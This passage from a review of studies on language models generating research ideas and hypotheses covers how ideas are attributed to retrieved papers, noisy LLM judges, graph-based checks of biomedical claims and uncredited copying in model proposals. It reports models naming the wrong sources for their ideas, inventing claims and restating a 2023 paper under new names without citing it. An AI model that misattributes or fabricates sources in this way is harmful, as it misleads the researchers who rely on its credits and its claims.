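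$$A_k=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}\mathrm{JS}\left(\pi_j,\pi_j^{-k}\right)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each of two probability distributions with their average *M*:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

Suppose the next word in an idea is "microphones", and the model gives it a probability of 0.6 with all the papers present. If removing one paper lowers the probability to 0.2, the divergence is about 0.12, treating all other words as a single outcome. If removing a different paper lowers it only to 0.55, the divergence is about 0.002. Each paper's share is its score divided by the total for all eight papers, and the paper with the largest share is the leading paper for that part.

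Each idea has four parts: motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. One or two papers were the main sources for all four parts in 79.3 per cent of ideas, and a single paper was the main source for all four in 39.5 per cent. Two ideas from the same set of eight papers shared a main source for a given part about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent if the source were chosen at random. So a system that retrieves eight papers often produces ideas that depend mainly on one or two of them, and the same papers tend to recur across ideas. Groups of ideas that drew on more varied sources were also more varied (a correlation of 0.70), though the experiment doesn't show which caused which.

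For example, Gemma 4 wrote five ideas from a single set of papers. The set included LangFlow, a method for generating text by gradually refining random noise, and TraceRouter, a method for finding and cutting the internal pathways that carry harmful content through a model. One idea proposed cutting these pathways in text generators like LangFlow's. TraceRouter's share of the core idea was 68 per cent, and LangFlow's share of the motivation was 52 per cent. TraceRouter also had the largest share of the core idea in three of the other four ideas.

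A paper's influence depends heavily on where it appears in the prompt. Wang and colleagues shuffled the same eight papers and found that whichever came first received 21.7 to 34.5 per cent of the attribution, depending on the model. No other position averaged more than 16.4 per cent. Doubling the length of an abstract added 4.6 points, but relevance to the topic had no clear effect of its own.

This is awkward for systems that put effort into ranking papers, because the top paper gets more weight just from being listed first. It also inflates the 40 per cent figure, because ideas from the same set share the same paper order.

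The method can understate a paper's influence. If two papers describe the same technique, removing either changes little, so both score low. Its scores correlate only moderately with people's judgments of which papers an idea drew on (0.45), but people agree with each other even less (0.36). Wang and colleagues also asked the models to name their sources after writing, and they named the leading paper for 78 per cent of idea parts. Swapping in the source list for a different idea from the same papers lowered this to 53 per cent, so the scores do reflect something specific to each idea.

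In one of the disagreements, GLM-4 proposed a method built on "Indra representations", which one of its eight papers had introduced. That paper received 83 per cent of the attribution, yet GLM-4 listed three other papers as its sources. An assistant that relied on GLM-4's list would not have cited the paper the method came from.

### Quality and novelty

Varied ideas are not necessarily good. GPT-5.6 Sol scored a sample of the ideas from 1 to 10 for validity, feasibility, significance and clarity. The average for the four 2025 models was 5.83 without papers and between 5.72 and 5.91 with them. Retrieval raised the significance score slightly and lowered the feasibility score from 6.06 to between 5.47 and 5.84. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored novelty against what it found in a web search, and its averages hardly differed between strategies.

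The results behind these averages differed by topic. For applications in science and cognition, all five strategies improved quality and reduced variety, while for reinforcement learning, all five reduced quality and increased variety.

How much the small differences mean depends on the judges' reliability. Three doctoral students from the researchers' group rated 20 of the ideas on the same scales. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two raters put the ideas in the same order and 0 means their orders were unrelated.

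| Score | LLM judge and average student | Pairs of students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Novelty against the supplied papers | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Novelty against a web search | 0.50 | 0.14 |

With only 20 ideas, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.66, so the quality scores may be almost unrelated to the students' judgments. The judge did better on novelty, but the students barely agreed with each other about novelty against the wider literature, so their ratings are a weak benchmark. Wang and colleagues scored quality on 4,500 of the 45,000 ideas and used web searches to check novelty on 900. A judge this noisy would also tend to hide a real difference, so "quality changed little" is weaker evidence than 45,000 ideas might suggest.

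The prompt also affects how well models judge novelty. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), changing the prompt lowered one model's score by as much as 55.8 points.

A separate comparison gives little reason to think that the judges missed a large improvement. *LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 alone with Chain of Ideas and SciPIP, both running on GPT-5, using 110 ideas from each. Its automated scorer rates an idea by repeatedly comparing it with conference papers that have known review scores. GPT-5 alone earned an overall rating of 3.69 out of 5, against 3.47 for Chain of Ideas and 2.62 for SciPIP. It also led on contribution and novelty, but SciPIP scored higher on soundness, with 3.24 against 2.87. The scorer agreed with experts on 71 to 79 per cent of pairs. Both systems do much more than retrieve papers, though, so some other step may have lowered their overall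 ratings.

Literature does help on one measure, groundedness. In *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026), three LLM judges gave ideas from direct prompting only 3.83 out of 10 for it. But a low score is expected for ideas written without any papers, because groundedness measures how well ideas are based on papers.

### Newer models need the papers for different reasons

Wang and colleagues ran four 2025 models and their 2026 successors on the same topics and paper sets, and found that retrieval's advantage in variety fell by 0.030 on the distance scale. Without papers, the newer models' ideas were more varied than their predecessors' by 0.027, while with papers variety stayed about the same.

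Quality, by contrast, fell with the newer models. The judge's scores dropped by 0.343 without papers but by only 0.094 with them, so the papers prevented most of the decline. It isn't clear why the newer models do worse without papers. They may explore more widely and produce weaker ideas as a result, which would fit both changes, but nobody has tested this.

Most of the average shift comes from two of the four families, Qwen and GLM. Gemma's quality effect hardly changed, and Nemotron's diversity effect rose slightly. The commercial models don't follow the trend, as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both got their best quality scores with no papers. A developer who tested retrieval on last year's model would have to test it again on a newer one.

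### Ideas that later appeared in print

In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) tried to evaluate research ideas without relying on anyone's opinion of them. A model writes ideas using only literature from before June 2023, and Jiang checks which of them resemble papers published afterwards.

Llama-3.3-70B wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics. Half came from a simplified version of ResearchAgent, which read a seed paper, then identified an open problem and proposed a method, retrieving more papers for each of those two steps. It produced one idea from each of ten seed papers per topic. For the other half, the same model received the topic name and a generic instruction to propose a research idea.

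Jiang then collected 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025 and converted ideas and papers to embeddings. An idea matched a paper if the paper was among its 20 nearest and their cosine similarity was at least 0.96. Every paper *p* had an impact score

$$h(p)=0.6\,\hat c(p)+0.4\,v(p)$$

where $\hat c(p)$ is its citation count, rescaled so that the least cited paper in the collection gets 0 and the most cited gets 1, and $v(p)$ is 1 if it appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea's score is the highest *h* among its matches, or 0 if it has none. Qwen3-32B also judged every idea on a scale from 1 to 10.

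| Measure | With retrieval | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas matching a later paper | 81% | 42% |
| Matching papers per idea | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| Mean HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Median HindSight score | 0.403 | 0 |
| LLM judge: overall | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| LLM judge: novelty | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| LLM judge: expected impact | 7.87 | 8.17 |
| LLM judge: feasibility | 7.68 | 7.09 |

The judge found no significant overall difference between ideas generated with and without retrieval, and rated those without it as more novel. But the HindSight score favoured retrieval by 2.5 to 1.

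Despite its name, that score depends little on citations for a typical idea. A few papers collect most of the citations, so $\hat c$ is close to 0 for nearly every other paper. The median score of 0.403 is almost certainly 0.4 for a conference and 0.003 for citations. Most of the ratio comes from the match rate, which is nearly twice as high with retrieval. Among ideas that matched anything, the average score was about 0.37 with retrieval and 0.28 without. This smaller gap also partly reflects the number of matches, because an idea that matches more papers is more likely to match one from a leading conference.

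### How far to trust the match rates

The dates are the most serious problem. Llama-3.3's knowledge runs to December 2023, six months past the literature cutoff. The model may have read any "future" paper from those six months, so the gap weakens the test, though Jiang calls it a safety margin. Jiang's showcase idea, a multimodal adapter to control image generation, matched IP-Adapter, a paper with 1,397 citations. IP-Adapter came out in August 2023, inside the gap.

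Both halves of the experiment used the same model, so leakage does not automatically favour retrieval. But a specific paper on image generation would probably help the model recall partly memorised follow-up work more than the words "diffusion models" would.

Jiang could have checked this by scoring matches from 2023 and matches from 2024 onwards separately. *IdeaTaste* (2026) did something similar for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose training data end in March 2026. The model's ideas scored higher on citation matching against papers from after that date, which it cannot have seen, than against earlier ones, and human papers showed the same shift. Leakage would instead have raised the model's scores against the earlier papers. *IdeaScientist* (2026) used a simpler check, giving five models the titles of ten papers from after its cutoff and asking what the papers contained. None showed reliable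 recall. This test is weaker, since a model can learn a research direction without being able to describe any one paper.

The result also depends on the similarity threshold. Jiang's embedding model gives nearly all AI texts a similarity between 0.91 and 0.98, so a match at 0.96 depends on small differences. At 0.93 almost every idea matches something, and retrieval leads by only 1.1 to 1. At 0.965 it leads by 3.8 to 1. Jiang chose 0.96 partly because it separated the two systems well, which makes the figure of 2.5 hard to interpret. Retrieval did lead at every threshold in the range.

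A high similarity score may also reflect specific wording more than foresight. The judge gave 8 out of 10 to a proposal for a game-theoretic framework for alignment between multiple agents, but the proposal was too broad to match any one paper. The generic prompt encourages broad proposals like this one, while a seed paper supplies a narrow problem and its vocabulary. The retrieval system also worked in two stages, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the seed paper, the further search and the more careful procedure.

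Jiang acknowledges that the score rewards conformity. An idea that nobody pursued within 30 months gets 0, however good it is. A less obvious flaw is that the test never compares ideas with papers from before June 2023, so an idea that repeats a 2022 paper would resemble that paper's many successors and could score very well.

Conformity also complicates Jiang's main argument against LLM judges. Among the ideas written with retrieval, those the judge rated more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang takes this as evidence that novel-sounding language misleads judges, which may well be right given what they praised. But a truly unusual idea also resembles few papers, so even a perfect judge of novelty would produce a negative correlation.

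### Starting papers or further search?

HindSight has no condition in which the model reads a seed paper but cannot search. Tang and Yang (2026) test a similar condition in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. They generated 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology, using five agent designs and five models. Every design started from five related papers. Four designs could search for more, but the fifth, a single prompt, could not.

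Search moved the ideas further from the starting papers. Their distance from the centre of those papers was 0.265 without search and 0.313 to 0.382 with it. Human-written papers that later cited the same starting papers were further still, at 0.410.

Adding search did not bring the ideas closer to where the field was heading. Tang and Yang listed the most common keywords in each field in the following year. Ideas from the single prompt covered 33.1 per cent of them, and ideas from the four designs with search covered between 23.4 and 32.8 per cent. Estimated citations, based on similar existing papers, were about the same with and without search. The designs with search also critique and revise their ideas in different ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of search either. Still, it suggests that much of HindSight's gap comes from having a paper to start from, and less from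 the searching that follows.

Reading more of each paper seems to matter less than which papers the model has. In *IdeaAnchor*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models the abstracts of five to seven papers and, in one version, relevant passages from the full text as well. GPT-5.4 checked each idea against criteria taken from the real paper that had built on the same work. The passages raised the share of criteria met from 24.6 to 25.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small model they had trained to meet such criteria. When GPT-5.4 compared whole proposals, it preferred the version with passages 77 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues read 100 pairs to see why, and found that the passages added baselines, settings and method details but rarely changed the problem or the direction.

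### What human raters have compared

Few studies have had people rate ideas in a way that isolates the effect of retrieval. The SciPIP evaluation came close, and its raters found ideas from retrieved papers more feasible but slightly less novel than brainstormed ones. HindSight's judge found the same pattern. Wang and colleagues' judge disagreed about feasibility, and it is unclear whether the difference comes from the models, the papers or the judge.

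In the *IdeaAnchor* project, three researchers rated proposals on six topics. The version with retrieval scored 3.7 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for the other version. However, its model also had extra training for the task, and according to the automated results, most of the improvement came from that training.

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the largest human evaluation, leaves retrieval out. It collected over 6,000 blind comparisons from 105 computer scientists. Every system received the same abstracts and could not search, so that differences in search results would not affect the ranking. Of five agent designs run on the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, one did far better than plain prompting and four did worse, so the rest of a system can matter a lot when retrieval is held constant. The evaluation also tested 14 LLM judges. The best agreed with the experts on overall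 quality 72.6 per cent of the time, and the gap between LLM judges and experts was especially clear on feasibility.

### Grounding against variety

The LLM judges used by Jiang and by Wang and colleagues both saw little difference in overall quality with retrieval. The two results seem to conflict because one reports a large benefit and the other almost none, but the large benefit is in the match rate. The tendency of ideas to resemble the retrieved papers can explain most of the gap between the match rate and the judges' ratings.

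Putting a paper in the prompt makes the generated idea more similar to that paper. In HindSight, this brings the idea closer to a specific line of work where later papers are likely to appear, so it matches them more often. In the larger experiment, it makes five ideas generated from the same papers more alike. A judge that reads one idea at a time cannot detect either effect.

Jiang's retrieval system also wrote each idea from a different seed, with ten seeds per topic, while the baseline ran the same prompt ten times per topic. If the baseline ideas clustered as they did for Wang and colleagues, many of the 100 were near-repeats, and the 42 per cent match rate is based on fewer than 100 independent attempts.

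The trade-off between grounding and variety applies when ideas draw on the same papers, and much of it disappears when they draw on different ones. Results from *Mechanist* (2026), a system that proposes hypotheses about how AI models work, are consistent with this. Without its knowledge graph, the system produced a less varied set of hypotheses, and variety stopped growing sooner as the set got larger.

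Giving a model different papers does not broaden the kinds of ideas it proposes. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave models the earlier work behind published papers and compared the models' ideas with those papers. The models kept proposing to bridge two lines of work or combine their methods, as Gemma 4 did with LangFlow and TraceRouter. The human papers framed problems and built contributions in many more ways. Similarly, 90.4 per cent of the ideas in Tang and Yang's study introduced a new method, but only 10.5 per cent posed a research question absent from the starting papers.

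Ten paper sets are enough to get most of the available variety. Fifty ideas from ten sets form 1,225 pairs, and only 100 of those pairs share a set. Using a new set for every idea would therefore raise the pooled variety by only about 0.007, even for the strategy with the widest gap between pooled and single-set variety (0.078). More variety is lost in the ordinary case, where a scientist asks an assistant for five ideas and it runs one search and writes all five from the results.

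## Does retrieved knowledge keep false claims out of hypotheses?

Ideas can be varied, specific and close to where their field is heading, and still rest on claims that the model made up. This matters most in subjects like biomedicine, where ideas are often hypotheses, claims about the world that an experiment can test. A hypothesis may well turn out to be false, but its premises should be true, because testing it can take years.

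In *Improving Scientific Hypothesis Generation with Knowledge Grounded Large Language Models*, Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether carbon tetrachloride, a toxic solvent, stimulates the gene SLC17A5, inhibits it, or has no relation to it. The model responded that there was evidence that the gene helps transport the solvent, and concluded that the solvent inhibits the gene. According to the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, the gene's protein instead moves sialic acid out of lysosomes, the cell's recycling compartments.

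### How KG-CoI checks a hypothesis

Xiong and colleagues built a system called KG-CoI, short for "Knowledge Grounded Chain of Ideas", to prevent and detect such inventions. The chain is the model's own reasoning, written as separate claims. The system is unrelated to Chain of Ideas, which follows a series of papers. It relies on PubTator3, a knowledge graph that text-mining programs extracted from the biomedical literature, and has three modules.

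The first module, which handles retrieval, searches the graph for chains of relations that join the two entities in the question. For the solvent and the gene, it finds (carbon tetrachloride, cause, liver failure) and (liver failure, associate, SLC17A5). A language model then turns the question and these relations into keywords for a search of PubMed abstracts. Since the question doesn't mention the liver, the graph also affects which papers the model reads.

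In the second module, a model receives the question, the relations and the abstracts, writes its reasoning one claim at a time, and then states the hypothesis.

The third module checks each claim. A program picks out the biological entities in the claim and looks up every triple that directly links two of them. GPT-4o-mini then decides whether any of these triples supports the claim. If $c_i$ is 1 when claim $i$ has support and 0 when it does not, the confidence score of a hypothesis with $N$ claims is

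$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

so a hypothesis with support for three of its four claims scores 0.75. The judge is imperfect. On 100 sample decisions, GPT-4o-mini agreed with two human annotators 74 and 72 per cent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 90 per cent of the time.

### Accuracy on hidden relations

To test the system, Xiong and colleagues hid links in PubTator3 and asked models to guess them. The right answer is "stimulate" for 100 of the 300 questions, "inhibit" for 100 and "no relation" for 100. Where papers disagreed, the researchers kept a relation only if fewer than half as many papers reported the opposite. For "no relation", they took random pairs that the graph does not link. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

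| Model | Direct answer | Step by step, no retrieval | Text only | Graph only | KG-CoI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | 56.7 | 68.7 | 60.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.0 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.3 | 74.3 | 75.7 | 83.3 | 86.0 |

KG-CoI scored highest with every model, but different models benefited from different parts of it. Compared with step-by-step reasoning without retrieval, GPT-4o gained 9 points with the graph alone and about 1 with text alone. Llama-3.1-8B gained 4 with the graph and 12 with text, perhaps because a small model stores less of the literature.

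The confidence score is harder to interpret, because a triple missing from the graph is weak evidence that a claim is false. The score was 3.3 points higher on average with KG-CoI than without retrieval, but with Llama-3.1-70B it fell from 35.2 to 30.8 per cent while accuracy rose. Even GPT-4o with KG-CoI, which answered 86 per cent of the questions correctly, scored only 44.2 per cent, so more than half of its claims had no support in the graph.

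The accuracy gains probably overstate how well the method works. The hidden relations had already been published, and the text search covered all PubMed abstracts, so a model might have remembered the answer or found it in a retrieved paper. The graph also still contains any findings that researchers later published because of a hidden link.

### TruthHypo and relations from the future

*Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by splitting PubTator by date. Its benchmark, TruthHypo, supplies only knowledge published before 2023 and asks about relations that first appeared from 2024 onwards, after the models' training data end. It includes only relations reported in more than one paper. The 2,024 questions concern chemicals and genes, diseases and genes, or pairs of genes, and the right answer to a third of them is "no relation".

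| Model | Memory only | With graph | With text | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 | 43.7 | 44.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.0 | 60.2 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.8 | 58.7 | 56.7 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o | 61.8 | 62.2 | 60.8 | 67.0 |

Each percentage has a standard error of about one point, so the smaller gaps mean little. Llama-3.1-70B was the only model for which the graph clearly beat text. GPT-4o improved on its answers from memory only when given both sources, and it gained 5 points, compared with nearly 12 in the earlier test. Llama-3.1-8B performed worst when given the most retrieved material.

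A second measure, which bears more directly on false claims, is the share of a model's proposed links that were real, whatever their type. GPT-4o scored 87.6 per cent from memory, 87.2 with the graph and 90.6 with text. The graph helped GPT-4o find more of the real links (84.9 per cent, up from 69.6) but did not reduce the share of false ones it proposed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the graph raised the share of proposed links that were real from 74.4 to 90.3 per cent.

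### Does a well-supported hypothesis tend to be true?

The same 2025 paper introduces KnowHD, which extends the claim check to text. It breaks a hypothesis and its reasoning into individual claims, then looks for support for each claim in up to eight PubMed abstracts, in the graph, or in both. The groundedness score is the share of claims that have support.

The groundedness score is somewhat useful for ranking hypotheses written under the same conditions. When GPT-4o-mini had both sources, 61.0 per cent of all its chemical–gene answers were correct, compared with 72.8 per cent of the answers with groundedness above 80 per cent. Having the model write five hypotheses and keeping the best-grounded one raised its overall accuracy from 59.9 to 63.4 per cent. Without retrieved knowledge, a majority vote among the five was more accurate than choosing by groundedness.

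Comparing hypotheses written from different sources is much less reliable, because text naturally supports hypotheses written from text. On the gene–gene questions, GPT-4o-mini was right 51.2 per cent of the time with text and 62.3 per cent with the graph. Yet the abstracts supported 76.4 per cent of the claims written from text and only 56.4 per cent of those written from the graph. Checking against both sources narrowed the gap but still favoured the less accurate set, by 84.5 per cent to 79.6. Among the well-grounded hypotheses that were wrong, Xiong and colleagues found some in which the model had only paraphrased its sources, which is an easy way to score well.

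They also tried the score on open-ended hypotheses. Two biomedical experts compared 54 pairs, each with one well-grounded and one poorly grounded hypothesis, and judged the well-grounded one more likely to be true 59 per cent of the time. The reported p-value of 0.027 matches a one-sided test on 108 independent judgments, two per pair. But the experts agreed on 80 per cent of pairs, so their judgments were hardly independent, and counting each pair once would give a p-value of about 0.09. The experts judged only plausibility, and no experiment tested whether the hypotheses were true.

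### Later tests of graph against text

Later work has not settled whether a graph adds much to plain text. In *BioVerge*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to predict 177 relations concerning diabetes that first appeared in 2024, choosing from twelve types of relation. It was right 43.4 per cent of the time with article text, 32.2 per cent with graph triples and 36.7 per cent with neither. When an agent ran its own searches over several rounds, triples alone did better than articles alone, at 32.2 per cent against 28.3 per cent. With so few questions, only the first gap between text and graph is likely to be more than chance.

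Results for ordinary question answering vary just as much. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) reports that plain text search does better on single facts, while graph search is better at connecting information from distant passages. Accuracy also depends on how a system searches its graph. On yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical abstracts, *SelfGraphRAG* (2026) reports 55.2 per cent accuracy for one graph method, 25.6 per cent for another and 51.6 per cent for text search. The text system got none of the questions right when the correct answer was "no", which would be a serious fault in a tool for rejecting false claims.

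*HypoKG* (Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar, 2026), the closest successor to these benchmarks, does not test whether hypotheses are true. The study merged three biochemical databases into a graph and took 550 paths from it, each leading from an enzyme to a rare disease through several intermediate steps. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote hypotheses from the enzyme alone, the enzyme and the disease, or the whole path. LLM judges scored the hypotheses out of 25.

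Models that saw only the enzyme tended towards familiar conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and averaged 12.4. Models that saw the whole path averaged 15.1 or 15.0, depending on the prompt, and models that saw only the two ends did best, averaging 16.7. The whole path helped on one criterion, whether the strength of a claim matched the evidence, where it scored 2.8 out of 5 against 2.6 for the two ends. Three experts who rated 55 paths found a larger gap, with 3.5 and 3.2 for the whole path against 2.1 for the two ends. Some of this gap comes from the criterion itself, since a model that sees only two names has hardly any evidence to match.

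Okonkwo and colleagues also shuffled the middle of each path. The evidence score fell from 2.8 to 2.0 for one of the two prompts, and novelty hardly changed. Yu and colleagues had also found no significant change in novelty when they shuffled the relations in their graph. Path structure seems to affect how closely a model's claims follow the evidence more than it affects their originality. But a hypothesis can follow a path faithfully and still be false, and the experts classed only about 40 per cent of the paths as directly supported at every step.

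A claim may match the knowledge graph even if the model didn't take it from there. Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026), in *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, tested three models on 100 problems in battery materials and found that hypotheses written without a graph still contained much of the graph's content, which the models already knew. The share of entities that Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated was 29 percentage points higher for a relevant graph than for a random one, while for Mistral-7B the gap was under one point.

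### What the check can and cannot catch

A graph check can test the premises of a hypothesis but cannot confirm the hypothesis itself, because a relation already in the graph would not be new. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes stronger checkers, such as proof assistants for mathematics, that test the new result directly. In biomedicine, only an experiment can do this.

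An empty search result is also easy to misread, because it could equally mean that a relation is undiscovered or that it does not exist. In an example from *BioVerge*, an agent proposed that heavy metals cause diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. It found no link between the two in the database and took this as a sign of novelty. It then read abstracts about metals and cancer, kidney damage, worms and algae, none of them about the eye, and gave its hypothesis 75 out of 100.

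The solvent and the gene show how the check deals with particular claims:

| Claim | Check against the graph | True? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon tetrachloride causes liver injury | supported | yes |
| SLC17A5 helps to transport carbon tetrachloride | no support | apparently invented |
| SLC17A5 is associated with liver failure | supported | doubtful |
| SLC17A5 transports sialic acid | supported only if the graph has this link | yes |
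| Carbon tetrachloride stimulates SLC17A5 | link hidden for the test | doubtful |

The check catches the invented transport claim, but it would also flag the true claim about sialic acid if the graph lacked that link.

It also misses faulty steps between claims. With KG-CoI, Llama-3.1-8B reasoned that the solvent causes liver injury and that liver injury is associated with the gene, and answered "stimulate". Both claims have support, but an association has no direction, so they support "inhibit" equally well.

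The doubtful rows are a more serious problem, because the graph itself is probably wrong. NCBI lists "AST" as another name for SLC17A5. In liver research, AST usually means aspartate transaminase, an enzyme that leaks into the blood when the liver is damaged, as in *Multi-cohort genome-wide association analyses reveal loci underlying circulating liver enzyme levels*. The program that built the graph probably mistook "AST" in papers on liver damage for the gene, which would explain why the graph links a gene for sialic acid transport to liver failure, fibrosis, cirrhosis and fatty liver. Such mix-ups are an old problem. In the *BioCreative III interactive task*, an evaluation of text-mining programs, some programs produced many false matches because abbreviations like BMI and MI are both clinical terms and gene names.

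If so, the benchmark's answer is wrong. With only text, all four models answered "no relation" because they found no evidence of a connection, which the benchmark counted as wrong. With KG-CoI, all four answered "stimulate", which it counted as right.

In that experiment, PubTator3 supplied the relations, checked the claims and determined the correct answers, so the procedure could not expose errors in the graph. TruthHypo's rule that more than one paper must report a relation removes stray extraction errors, but not those that arise when the program misreads the same abbreviation in several papers. A person who opened a few of the papers behind the link between SLC17A5 and liver failure would probably notice that they were about a blood test.

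## How often are generated ideas already published?

A hypothesis can rest on true premises and still waste a researcher's time because it has already been published. Two studies used human experts to examine this and reached seemingly opposite results. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) found that researchers rated a model's proposals as more novel than proposals by other researchers. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), experts searched for the origins of model-generated proposals and found that about a quarter consisted largely of other people's work.

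Most of the proposals in both studies came from AI-Researcher, the retrieve-and-rank system used as a baseline for Graph2Idea. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-2024 model, so the rates below are for an old model.

### How AI-Researcher writes a proposal

Given a topic, such as prompting methods that reduce false statements, the model searches the Semantic Scholar database, choosing each search based on earlier results. It stops at 120 papers, then scores each from 1 to 10 on relevance, whether it reports experiments, and whether it might inspire a new project.

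Si and colleagues assumed that only a few ideas in a large batch would be good, so their system writes 4,000 short seed ideas per topic. Each prompt contains the titles and abstracts of ten papers picked at random from the top of the ranking, six example ideas summarised from real papers, and the titles of all the ideas so far, with a request not to repeat them. The model still repeated many ideas, and about 200 of the 4,000 were left after a program removed every idea whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to an earlier one.

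The model expands the surviving ideas into full proposals, each with a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. It then ranks them in a five-round tournament. In each round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares pairs of proposals with the same number of wins, and the winner gets a point. On conference submissions with known outcomes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4 per cent of the time. A filter also drops proposals that a model considers already published.

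### What the reviewers thought

Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers in language technology, who each chose one of seven topics and wrote a proposal on it. The system wrote proposals on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and experts in a small test could not tell the researchers' proposals from the system's. In a third condition, Si picked the best of the system's proposals by hand. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, scoring each proposal from 1 to 10.

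| Criterion | Researchers' proposals | System's own top picks | Picked by Si |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The novelty gap was statistically significant whether the analysis counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The result for excitement was less robust, and the system's own picks were no better overall than the researchers' proposals.

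The researchers' ideas were probably not their best, though. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43 per cent of their past ideas, roughly the median. The reviewers also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. When half of them sorted the proposals into the best and worst quarters, the other half matched that sorting 56.1 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

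### Hunting for the source

Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to presume that each document was plagiarised and to look for the papers it came from. They ran AI-Researcher on new topics, and each of 12 experts took the three proposals, out of five, that were closest to their own field. That gave 36 documents. Another 14 were examples that the builders of such systems had published themselves: four proposals from Si and colleagues, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that writes whole papers, experiments included. Gupta and one of the other experts rated those, which makes 13 experts in all. They used this scale:

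| Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | The method matches, step for step, the method of one or two earlier papers |
| 4 | A significant part of the method comes from two or three earlier papers, without credit |
| 3 | Clear similarity to some earlier papers, but no exact correspondence with any small set of them |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance, mostly novel |
| 1 | Completely novel |

When an expert gave a 4 or a 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the source paper's authors whether they agreed. Twelve of the 50 documents (24 per cent) kept a score of 4 or 5 after this check. Six more had such a score from the expert but no confirmation, for a total of 36 per cent. The published version adds that the experts found partial overlap in a further 32 per cent. Only two documents got a 1.

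The copied documents include two of the four proposals from Si and colleagues and three of the ten AI Scientist papers.

### The "Semantic Resonance" proposal

One of those two proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", addresses the familiar problem that language models state wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Users would therefore like a number for how far to trust each answer.

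Lin, Trivedi and Sun had published a method for this in 2023, in *Generating with Confidence*. If you ask a model five times for the capital of Australia and get answers such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "Canberra, not Sydney", they all mean the same thing and the model is probably sure. If the five answers name four cities, it is guessing. The method turns this into a score by drawing a graph of the answers, with stronger links between those closer in meaning, and measuring how far the graph splits into separate clusters.

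| *Generating with Confidence* | The generated proposal |
| --- | --- |
| Sample several answers to one question | Generate several reasoning paths for one problem |
| Score every pair of answers for similarity of meaning | Score every pair of paths for similarity of meaning |
| Join the answers in a graph, weighting each link by similarity | Join the paths in a "resonance graph", weighting each link by similarity |
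| Compute uncertainty from how the graph divides into clusters | Cluster the graph and compute uncertainty from the clusters |

Unlike Lin and colleagues' paper, the proposal compares whole chains of reasoning and not just answers, and a researcher could reasonably test whether that works better. But this would be a small extension of the paper, which the proposal doesn't cite. The word "resonance" makes the method sound like something from another field and makes the original paper harder to find with a keyword search.

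Si and colleagues' reviewers gave this proposal an average overall score of 6 out of 10, more than a point above the average for the researchers' proposals.

The proposal's resemblance to the 2023 paper could have come from retrieval or from training data. A peer reviewer suggested that retrieval might be the cause, but Gupta and Pruthi pointed out that AI-Researcher's prompt tells the model not to copy or build on the papers it has retrieved. The model can try to follow that instruction for the ten abstracts in front of it, but it has no comparable list of what it absorbed in training, and the 2023 paper was old enough to be in the training data. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) uses the term "automated plagiarism" for missing credit that results from how the text is generated rather than from anybody's intent. It argues for this explanation without measuring it, and Gupta and Pruthi's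 study can't distinguish between the two explanations either.

### Why the instructions changed the result

A reviewer scoring an idea's novelty will mostly ask whether it sounds familiar, and will give it a decent score if it doesn't. An expert who has been told that a source exists keeps looking after the first search fails, and tries other terms for the same method. This makes the expert much more likely to find the source when the text has renamed everything.

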